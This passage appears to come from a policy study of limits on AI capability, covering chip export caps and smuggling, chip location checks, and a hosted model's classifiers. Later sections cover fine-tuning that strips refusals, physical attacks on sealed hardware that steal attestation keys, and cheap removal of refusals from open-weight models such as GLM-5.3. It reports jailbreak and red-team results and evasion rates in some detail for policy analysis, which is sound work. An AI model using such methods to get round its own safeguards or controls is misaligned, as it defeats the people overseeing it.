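| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The H20 fell 32 points short of the milder category on the score. Because the new rule ignored link speed, Nvidia could restore the chip's full 900 GB/s link. The rule also did not cover memory speed, which matters a great deal when a finished model answers questions, because the chip repeatedly reads the model's weights from memory. The H20 reads its memory at about 4 terabytes per second, nearly 20% faster than the H100, so it was a good chip for running models, though a poor one for training them.

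In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20 too. Nvidia expected this to cost up to $5.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). Three months later the government told Nvidia it could resume sales, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

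### Training a leading model on capped chips

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave the best public demonstration of how little the link cap achieved. According to its technical report, it trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days on all the chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $5.6 million, not counting salaries or earlier experiments. The model was competitive with the best American models of the time.

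DeepSeek's engineers put a lot of effort into communication between chips. They set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage the movement of data, and scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while results were on their way. They also limited how many servers each piece of text could be sent to.

DeepSeek gave up 20 of 132 units, or 15%, but the cap does not account for all of that loss. The cap applied to the fast link between chips inside one server. Connections between servers were slower still, and Nvidia had not cut their speed, so a company with H100s would have needed many of the same techniques. Even so, DeepSeek legally evaded the cap by getting the result it was meant to prevent while it was still in place.

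### Smuggled and rented chips

Companies that wanted faster chips could also smuggle them. In the most careful public estimate, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to work from court papers, online advertisements and interviews with traders. Even the low estimate is almost five times the number of chips DeepSeek needed for its training run.

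American prosecutors have brought several large cases.

- In November 2025 they charged four people in Florida with sending 400 A100s to China and attempting to send newer chips.
- In December 2025 they announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Workers had relabelled the chips with an invented brand name.
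- In March 2026 they charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over the diversion of servers to China. A company in South-East Asia had bought about $2.5 billion worth of them. According to the indictment, the group set up dummy servers to fool inspectors.

Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers worth about $390 million. These cases all involve the diversion of full-speed chips, so the smugglers had no cap to remove. The dummy servers also show why an inspector who counts machines in a warehouse may learn very little. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted. In December 2026 he acknowledged to senators that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to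 China*.

A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet. For years this was mostly legal, because the export rules applied to where a chip went and who received it, and a renter receives only the results. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that a Shanghai company had arranged access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, in a Jakarta data centre. By the end of November 2026 the Commerce Department had issued new rules on remote access, which affect Malaysia and Singapore in particular, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

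Renting out chips leaves the supplier more control than selling them. The owner of the data centre can cut off a customer at any time, which is impossible once a chip has been smuggled.

### Checking where a chip is

Speed caps do not address smuggling, so researchers and legislators have looked for limits that do. The simplest proposal is location verification, in which a chip proves roughly where it is.

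Satellite positioning is poorly suited to checking a chip's location, since data centres block the signals and a smuggler can fake them. The usual design instead estimates the chip's distance from how long it takes to reply to a message.

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied, and notes the time taken.

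Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, and the message has to go there and back. A reply after *t* milliseconds therefore means that the chip is at most

*d* = 100 × *t*

kilometres away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 km. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26. Its owner can delay the reply and make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer.

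The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to tell Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across the water, but more than enough to tell either from mainland China.

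To cheat, a smuggler would have to extract the secret key from the chip and install it in a device near the server. The smuggler would have to attack each chip separately, so the cost per chip would not fall as it does with copied software. It would be easier to disconnect the chip from the internet. The government would then know that the chip had stopped replying, which would help an investigation, but the chip would keep working. Relocation detection in machine tools goes further by stopping the machine.

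### Chips that expire or refuse to join a cluster

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, proposed a stricter design called offline licensing. Each chip would carry a permit for a certain amount of use. When the permit ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until its owner loaded a new one. The maker would sign each permit for one chip only. The owner could load it from a memory stick, so the chip would not need an internet connection. A smuggled chip would run until its permit ran out, and the maker could then decline to issue another.

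This would fix the weakness that let Western machine tools keep working in Russia after their makers had left. But the customer has much more at stake with chips. Suppose a company has smuggled in 10,000 chips worth $30,000 each. If a laboratory can disable the licence check for $1,000 a chip, the company pays $10 million to keep $300 million worth of equipment running. A flaw in the chip's internal software would be worse, because a single program could unlock every chip. A maker that adopted offline licensing would need to get the design right before shipping, or be able to force owners to install fixes.

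RAND's other design, the fixed set, limits how many chips can work together. The maker would group chips in the factory so that each exchanged data at full speed within its group but only slowly with chips outside it. A company could buy enough chips for ordinary work but could not easily join thousands into a cluster to train a large model. The idea closely resembles the 1994 proposal for transputer boards whose links did not reach the edge connector.

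DeepSeek's work shows how far good engineers can reduce the need for fast links, so a fixed set of chips would have to slow outside connections far more than the H800 did. It would also do little to stop a customer from running a finished model, which often fits within one set.

Neither design is in commercial use. Both would require changes to the chip or its internal software, so they could not restrict the millions of chips that customers already own.

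### The argument over remote control

In August 2025, Nvidia publicly opposed a suggestion by some American policymakers to fit exported chips with switches that could disable them. It said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers would find and use them (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025)). It cited the Clipper chip of the 1990s as a precedent.

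China had objected a few days earlier, and its objection did more commercial damage. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a backdoor, citing American proposals for tracking. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. The suggestion that the chip could be controlled remotely gave Chinese customers a reason to choose domestic chips, which have no American limits.

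Supporters reply that location verification is not a kill switch. A chip that answers a timing message doesn't have to accept any commands, and recent Nvidia chips already contain the necessary secret keys, which they use for confidential computing. This seems right, and it greatly weakens Nvidia's security argument against location checks. The argument still applies to offline licensing, because a maker that can refuse to renew a permit can shut a chip down, though more slowly than with a kill switch. A government could order the maker to do this to an ally as well as an adversary.

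The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that mandatory chip tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors a tracking bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

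On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. The Commerce Department uses the records in its audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*), a small share of the millions that Nvidia has sold. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and smugglers who never sign up as cloud companies won't be using the tool.

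### Sales and legislation in December 2026

By then the United States had moved away from capped chips. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China in return for a 25% fee, and the government began reviewing applications case by case instead of refusing them by default (Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*). The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100, so it scores about 15,800, over six times the H20's score. The chip itself carried no restriction, and the government relied on choosing who could buy it.

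An American official told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of these chips had reached China (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China was now restricting imports as well. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries. The United States had reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China (James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

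Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in its latest quarter and then stopped. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, announced the halt on 17 November (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast, according to Betz (2026) in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. Kress was standing in for Huang, who had resigned the week before (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)) and returned by the end of the month.

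The scandal helped a set of bills that had been moving slowly. Foster's bill, the Chip Security Act, dates from May 2025. In July 2026 legislators moved to add it and two other measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the leading legislators to agree. One of the other measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad. As of 5 December, Congress had not passed the combined bill, though Faisal notes that it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

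The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to ensure that advanced AI chips are tracked after export. As drafted, the bill allows timing signals from the chip, site inspections, or a written statement from the company, Newsroom America reports. If the department accepts inspections and statements, manufacturers could comply without changing the chips.

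## Hosted models and sealed hardware, which keep the weights from the customer, from 2020

A company that trains AI models can sell access to a model without handing it over, whereas a chipmaker has to hand over the chip. OpenAI began doing this in June 2020, when it offered its language model GPT-3 as a service over the internet. It said it did so partly for safety, because it could widen access gradually and cut off customers who used the model for harassment or spam.

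Customers of a hosted model can evade its safeguards but cannot delete them, because the safeguards run on computers that only the seller controls. Somebody would have to steal the weights to remove them. Anthropic acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unrestricted model's biological capabilities, for example by theft.

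### From the account check to suspension

Anthropic, an American AI company, released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and described its safeguards in unusual detail, so Fable 5 is a good example of what the seller of a hosted model controls at each stage of a request.

The first stage is the account check, in which the seller decides who may send requests. The seller can ask for anything from a credit card to proof of what an organisation does. The check doesn't stop someone who has stolen a customer's password. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers.

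The next safeguard is a set of filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers. Cybersecurity has two. The first is a probe, a small program that screens all traffic using the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. The probe passes anything suspicious to the second filter, a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Because the second filter processes only what the probe has flagged, Anthropic can use a fairly capable model for it.

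If the filters let a request through, the model itself may still refuse. Without filters, the model behind Fable responded harmlessly to 97.1% of a set of harmful requests in seven languages. With the filters on, the figure was 96.9%, a difference within the margin of error. The new filters therefore add almost nothing against ordinary harmful requests. Anthropic built them for a few subjects where it thinks a skilled attacker would gain most.

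The filters also act on the model's output, which matters most in long tasks, where the model runs programs and reads the results over many turns. In one test, where the task was to write attacks on browser software, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. The early turns may have been harmless preparation, but the attacker keeps whatever the model did before the filters flagged the attempt.

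The last two stages come after the model answers. The seller can store conversations and search them for patterns that don't show up in any single request, such as one job split across several accounts, and then suspend the accounts. In the cost test, the earlier stages raise *C*, the cost of getting the forbidden result, and the last two raise *p*, the chance of getting caught.

### One model in two editions

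Fable 5, which is for the general public, has the same weights as Mythos 5. When Fable's filters detect a request about cybersecurity, or about most of biology and chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The filters also cover work on building leading AI models and attempts at distillation (training a competing model on Fable's answers). Programmers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal with a reason by default, but can choose to have Opus answer instead.

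Mythos is the same model with some of these filters switched off. It cost the same at launch, $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $50 per million of output, but Anthropic offers it only to vetted organisations. The first were members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for companies that defend important software. Glasswing had started in April with about 50 partners, and Anthropic was adding about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic also planned an edition for biologists with the biology filters off and the cybersecurity filters on.

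Anthropic has two editions because a filter can examine a request but has little information about who sent it. A security tester who breaks into a client's network with permission sends much the same requests as a criminal. Anthropic says in a post on Fable's cybersecurity safeguards that the two differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. It therefore blocks such requests for everyone on Fable, and lets vetted customers make them on Mythos. This resembles the old licensing of supercomputers, which also depended on knowing the buyer. A dishonest employee of a vetted company, or a thief with its password, could still divert the less restricted edition without evading any filter.

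The weaker the substitute model is, the more the arrangement withholds from the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic's own results support that claim for some tasks but not others.

| Test without filters | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that produced a working attack on the Firefox browser's script engine | 88.4% | 8.8% |
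| Share of the steps towards attacking Chrome's script engine | 78% | 40% |
| Known software flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

Rerouting removes nine-tenths of the capability in the first test but very little in the last, so an attacker who only wants to reproduce known flaws has little reason to evade Fable's filters. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, but they are weaker.

### How long the filters hold, and how the seller repairs them

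Anthropic says that it and outside testers spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to evade the filters. They mainly looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks most or all of the forbidden tasks. Nobody had found one by the time of release.

The most impressive result is from a public contest, in which contestants found two jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. Each jailbreak worked for only one of the simpler tasks. But the contestants were attacking Opus 4.8 protected by similar filters, and they could not automate their attempts through Anthropic's programming interface or go back a step after a block, as real attackers can. An automated attacker that Anthropic built, which could go back and try again for up to 400 turns, got Fable to complete 5% of a set of short tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8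 and 73% for the model before that.

Skilled testers did better than the contestants. Within a few hours, testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a way to get answers to single questions about attacking software. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, used one strategy to exploit a flaw in Firefox and needed five days to adapt it to the final filters. This was again on Opus 4.8 with Fable-like filters. Anthropic says it expects the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. These results fit that expectation, but they also suggest that a patient expert will eventually get something through.

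A few days of protection is worth more on a hosted model than on an open-weight one, because the seller can block a method of evasion for everybody, and nobody can keep an old copy of the model on which it still works. Suppose a method takes $20,000 of expert work and earns a criminal $1,000 a day. If the seller blocks it after 14 days, the criminal has lost $6,000. The method is profitable only if it works for more than 20 days.

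Anthropic's first big repair took about that long. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The technique seems to have given attackers little, since weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 from China, could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has since proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, on which a method scores zero if it gives attackers nothing they can't already do with existing tools.

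The repair made the product worse for honest customers, since the new filter flagged more harmless programming requests. Some false alarms are unavoidable when attackers are rare. If 100 of 100,000 conversations are malicious, and a filter catches all 100 but flags 4,000 conversations, or 4%, only one flagged conversation in 40 is malicious. (Anthropic put Fable's actual rate at launch below 5%.) A seller that suspended every flagged account would ban 39 innocent customers for each attacker. Passing flagged requests to a weaker model penalizes innocent customers much less, so the seller can use a stricter filter.

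Customers still notice the effects of these safeguards. When Fable returned in July after a suspension, users complained that it had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) recounts that an outside tester found the weights unchanged and a filter sending the hardest tasks to Opus. Anthropic itself reported a loss of performance in the next version, Fable 5.1. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, the cybersecurity filters lowered the model's score on tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. paddo also points out that in Anthropic's own attack tests of the new version, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. That weaker model had become easier to break, though breaking it was less valuable to an attacker.

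A seller can loosen a filter as easily as tighten it. At launch, Fable's filters caught almost all biology requests, including ordinary questions about health. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology filter should catch, used them to produce new training examples and retrained the filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests rerouted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so drug developers gained little. Anthropic has kept the two editions, Fable and Mythos, through two upgrades. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from 9 November, again describes one underlying model, and directs security and biomedical organisations that want Mythos to verification programmes.

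### Fine-tuning a model that stays on the server

Some customers want to change a model's behaviour more than instructions allow, for example to make it write in a company's house style. Hosted fine-tuning lets them do this without receiving the weights. The customer uploads a file of example conversations, the seller trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer sends requests to that copy. OpenAI offered this for GPT-3 in 2021 and, in August 2023, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind the first versions of ChatGPT.

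Fine-tuning gives customers some influence over the weights. Refusal training also works by changing the weights, so the seller has to prevent customers from undoing that training. OpenAI used its moderation software and GPT-4 to screen the examples customers uploaded and reject data that would teach the model something harmful. Researchers have defeated this kind of screening more than once.

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a public collection of harmless instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from about 5% to over 30%. Training a model to be helpful in general seems to weaken its tendency to refuse. Screening the data would not catch this, because the data is harmless.

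OpenAI therefore began testing the fine-tuned model as well. It sends the model requests from 13 categories of harm and blocks the model from use if too many answers in any category fail. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o in August 2024, it said it would keep running such tests automatically and monitor how customers used their models. A model that a customer has trained to misbehave only in special circumstances may still pass these tests, because the tester would have to guess the circumstances.

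Filters outside the model are harder for the customer to affect, because they run as separate programs and are not trained on the customer's examples. Even if fine-tuning removes every refusal from the model, its answers still pass through the same output filter. The filter only helps if it can recognise harm in whatever style or format the customer has taught the model to use. The seller also keeps the fine-tuned copy on its own servers and can delete it.

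The simplest way for sellers to limit the danger is to choose which models customers can fine-tune. In 2025 OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-4.1, and Google offered the same for Gemini 2.5. Anthropic offered it for one small, older model, Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon's cloud. The launch post for Fable 5 describes access by subscription, programming interface and cloud companies, and does not offer fine-tuning. If a customer strips the refusals from a small, older model, the result is probably no more dangerous than an open-weight model that anyone can download.

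### Encrypted weights on the customer's own site

Some organisations can't send their data to an outside server. A military network may have no internet connection, and a bank may face laws about where its records can be sent. A developer could give such a customer the weights and rely on a contract, or it could use confidential computing, which runs software in a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The developer delivers the weights in encrypted form, and the machine receives the key only after passing a check.

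1. When the machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the program.
2. The developer's key server sends a fresh random number, so that the machine can't replay an old answer.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key that the chipmaker put into it. This step is called remote attestation.
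4. The key server checks the signature against the chipmaker's records and the fingerprint against a list of approved software.
5. If both match, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only the sealed part of that processor can open. The weights exist in readable form only inside the sealed hardware.

The developer can include the input and output filters in the approved software, so that the fingerprint covers them as well as the program that runs the model. If the customer deletes a filter, the fingerprint changes and the hardware does not receive the key. This is a large improvement on an open-weight model, as long as the hardware stays sealed.

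A sealed processor protects the weights and the filters, but it does not prevent jailbreaks, which rely on cleverly worded requests and leave both intact. Users could similarly evade the Clipper chip without opening it. The customer may even have an advantage over users of a hosted model, because on an isolated machine they can try as many jailbreaks as they like without the developer seeing them.

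Among the leading American developers, Google has the clearest commercial product of this type. Since August 2025 it has offered its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, which runs on servers in the customer's own building and can operate with no outside connection. Nvidia, which supplies the chips, says its confidential computing keeps the customer's requests private and protects the model's owner against unauthorised access and tampering. Anthropic's customers reach Fable through the company or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so its weights stay in data centres that the customer does not control. In 2025 OpenAI installed one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Unlike most customers, the laboratory has armed guards and an owner with its own reasons to keep the weights secret.

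### What physical access does to the seal

Chipmakers designed confidential computing mainly for rented computers. A hospital that rents a server wants assurance that the cloud company's staff, or another customer who has broken into the system, can't read its records. These attackers work through software. When the machine is on the customer's own site, the developer worries about the customer, who has physical access to it and plenty of time to work on it in private.

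In 2025, researchers announced two attacks that break the protections of sealed hardware if the attacker has physical access to the computer. Battering RAM, announced in September by a group from KU Leuven and two British universities, broke the protections of Intel's and AMD's server processors with equipment that cost about $50. TEE.fail, announced in October by researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, did the same to newer machines for under $1,000. The TEE.fail team also extracted the secret keys that processors use for attestation. An attacker with such a key can make an open machine pass for a sealed one, and the key server would then send the decryption key to a computer whose owner can read everything. The team showed that this also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, which rely on the main processor in the same server.

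The chipmakers did not dispute that the attacks worked. Intel and AMD said their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this sort, and Nvidia said physical controls reduce the risk. Those answers are reasonable for a cloud company, which can lock the building and watch its staff. They are much less useful to a developer that ships weights to a customer it doesn't trust, because the customer controls physical access to the hardware.

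The economics also favor the attacker. An attacker needs physical access to the hardware, as with a machine tool's relocation detector, but has to open only one server, because the weights copied from it will run on any suitable computer without the filters. If a skilled team charged $1 million on top of the cheap equipment, that would still be a small fraction of the cost of training a leading model. A developer that sells to 500 sites has to trust every one of them.

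No public report describes anyone stealing a commercial model's weights this way, but this is only weak reassurance because few leading models are sold in this form. Chipmakers can also improve their designs. Older, smaller sealed devices, such as the modules that hold banks' encryption keys, erase their secrets when sensors detect somebody opening the case. Building a whole rack of AI servers to that standard would be expensive, and technicians would still need a way to replace failed parts.

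### Anti-tamper rules for exported weapons

Arms exporters have long faced the same problem, because a country that buys a missile can take it apart, and so can anyone who captures or steals it. The US Defense Department has had a policy on anti-tamper protection since 1999. Its 2015 directive defines this as engineering meant to "prevent or delay" the exploitation of critical technology. The directive covers both weapons for American forces and export versions. Typical measures are encrypted software and coatings that destroy a chip when somebody tries to examine it.

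The word "delay" makes this a more modest requirement than the MTCR's old clause about items that cannot be removed. A design secret in a radar or a missile loses its value once the next generation is in service, so protecting it for ten years may be as good as protecting it forever. Model weights lose value faster, so a seal that lasted two years might be enough for most purposes, if the developer could be confident it would last that long.

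Protection of this kind is difficult to add late. In 2004 the GAO found that managers of weapons programmes struggled to apply the anti-tamper policy. They disagreed about which technologies were critical, and the protection could add cost and delay or reduce performance. Congress later set up a pilot programme to design export features, including anti-tamper protection, into weapons from the start. AI servers present a similar problem, because their makers designed them for speed and would have to change the hardware to resist physical tampering by an owner.

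The weapons rules also have support that an AI developer would lack. The customer is usually a government, which signs an agreement and wants to be able to buy spare parts and more weapons later. American officials check some exported weapons, such as Stinger missiles, against lists of serial numbers. And someone who learns how a missile's guidance works must still build a factory to copy it, whereas stolen weights are ready to use. The comparison suggests that developers should sell sealed models first to customers they would almost trust with the weights anyway, and should inspect the machines.

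### Privacy, uptime and dependence

Keeping the weights from customers has drawbacks for them, most obviously a loss of privacy. Many businesses had contracts under which Anthropic deleted their conversations at once. With Fable 5, it began keeping all of them for 30 days. Anthropic says the change also covered customers with such contracts who bought Claude through the Amazon, Google or Microsoft clouds. The company promised not to train models on this data and to log every time an employee looked at it, but many regulated businesses still found the rule hard to accept.

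In September Anthropic announced a compromise. Businesses will be able to store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software searches them for signs of misuse. Warnings go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before. This should work well against a stolen password or a rogue employee, because the customer wants to stop both. It is much weaker when the customer is the attacker, because the warning then goes to the attacker, though the filters that act during the conversation still apply.

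A hosted model can also become unavailable. A US order of 12 June barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. Companies that had built their products on Fable had to switch models or wait 19 days, until it became available again on 1 July.

Customers also depend on the seller's honesty. Fable's original safeguards against building rival AI models made answers less useful without notifying the user, for instance by changing the request before the model received it. Anthropic disclosed this practice in the system card and withdrew it within 48 hours, after an angry reaction, as thezvi recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Such requests now go to an Opus model, with a notice. A seller that disclosed nothing could have continued the practice much longer, because customers can't easily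 tell whether a poor answer is due to the model's limits or the seller's interference.

When a sealed model runs on the customer's site, the conversations stay in the building, and the model keeps running if the seller's servers fail. But the developer can't see the conversations to check them for misuse, and a repaired filter does nothing until the customer installs it. The developer could regain some control by making the decryption key expire. A 30-day key would have kept a customer's model running through Fable's 19-day absence, but it would also let a diverted machine run for up to 30 days.

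## Refusals trained into open-weight models, from 2023

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so customers don't have to break into hardware to reach them, as they would with a sealed server. Any safeguard therefore has to work on a computer that the customer controls completely. The usual safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

### How refusal training works

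During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. Casper and colleagues point to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. The developer then trains the model on a much smaller amount of material to make it a useful assistant. This later stage includes refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on harmful requests and adjusts its weights to make refusals more likely.

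A simplified calculation shows what this changes. To write, a model gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose only two openings are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer, and the refusal scores higher by *d*. The chance of a refusal is then

*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

The model refuses 1% of the time at *d* = −4.6 and 99% of the time at *d* = 4.6. Refusal training raises *d* from the lower value towards the higher one. It can do this without changing the model's knowledge of chemistry or software, and anyone who lowers *d* again can get the answers back.

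Refusal training mostly changes when a model uses an ability, and leaves the ability in place. Once a model has learned something, developers can't easily remove that knowledge.

### Why filters get left behind

When the Chinese developer Z.ai announced its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it described screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training the model to reject malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters. Only the training is in the weights. Separate programs do the screening and monitoring, and Z.ai can run them for people who use GLM-5.3 on its servers.

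A developer can publish its filters with the weights, and many companies will want the filters. But whoever downloads the weights chooses the software that runs them, and can leave the filters out.

### Cheap removals in 2023 and 2024

Researchers discovered early that refusals were easy to remove. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues removed them from Llama 2 for under 200 dollars. A year later, Dmitrii Volkov removed them from Llama 3 70B in 30 minutes on a single AI chip, which would cost a dollar or two to rent for that long.

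Training on harmless data could also weaken a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues weakened those of the hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on a public collection of ordinary instructions. When they trained a small Llama 2 model on the same collection, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 0.3% to about 16%. A likely reason is that the collection contained few refusals, so the training rewarded the model almost entirely for answering.

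Honest companies often fine-tune open models for their own work. Unless they test the result, they may unintentionally give their customers a model that refuses less than the original.

### What CAISI found in GLM-5.2

Llama 2 could do little harm with or without its refusals. The models people can download in 2026 are far more capable. Z.ai, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded in 2019, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with general abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

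CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 questions about attacking computer systems, each with an openly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them. Public jailbreaks didn't help much in getting past the refusals, and the answers they produced tended to contain less useful detail than answers to questions asked without a jailbreak.

It also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that required developing an attack on the Chrome browser's script engine in up to 300 turns. The tasks stated no malicious purpose, and the model never refused, so an attacker would not have needed to remove its safeguards for this kind of work. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than the American models in the comparison but less often than the other Chinese ones.

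CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusals intact throughout its testing. Because anyone who has the weights can remove those refusals, CAISI described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### The two-week delay for GLM-5.3

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 but trained it further on long and varied programming tasks. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, says cyber capability grew faster than expected as this training expanded. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai's score rose from 24.4% to 54.4% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine. Training after pretraining can evidently add skills as well as change behaviour, if the developer rewards those skills.

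On 14 August Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it finished security tests and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners got access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Three days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably speed up attacks.

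The weights were public by early September. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the licence makes very large hosting companies seek Z.ai's approval but leaves almost everyone else free to use the model.

The delay gave the partners a head start on finding flaws and gave Z.ai time to improve the refusals, but it gave the company no control over the model after release. Z.ai admitted this when it announced the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Altered versions appeared online within days of the release.

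### Anthropic removes the refusals

On 29 September Anthropic reported that simple techniques overcame GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of its own simulated tests (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) breaks the result down by technique, with 50 runs of each.

| Technique | Runs in which GLM-5.3 complied |
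|---|---|
| An evasion that also works over a network | 64% |
| An evasion that Anthropic's own service does not permit | 92% |
| Removal of the refusals from the weights | 100% |

Claude refused when the researchers tried the first technique on it. The other two need access that Anthropic does not give its customers.

Complying with all 50 requests doesn't prove that the altered GLM-5.3 never refuses. A model that refused 6% of the time would comply 50 times in a row in about one attempt in twenty (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045). On another set of clearly harmful requests, the altered model refused between 2% and 12%, compared with over 90% before the change. Its performance on science questions did not drop, so by that measure the change did not make it less capable.

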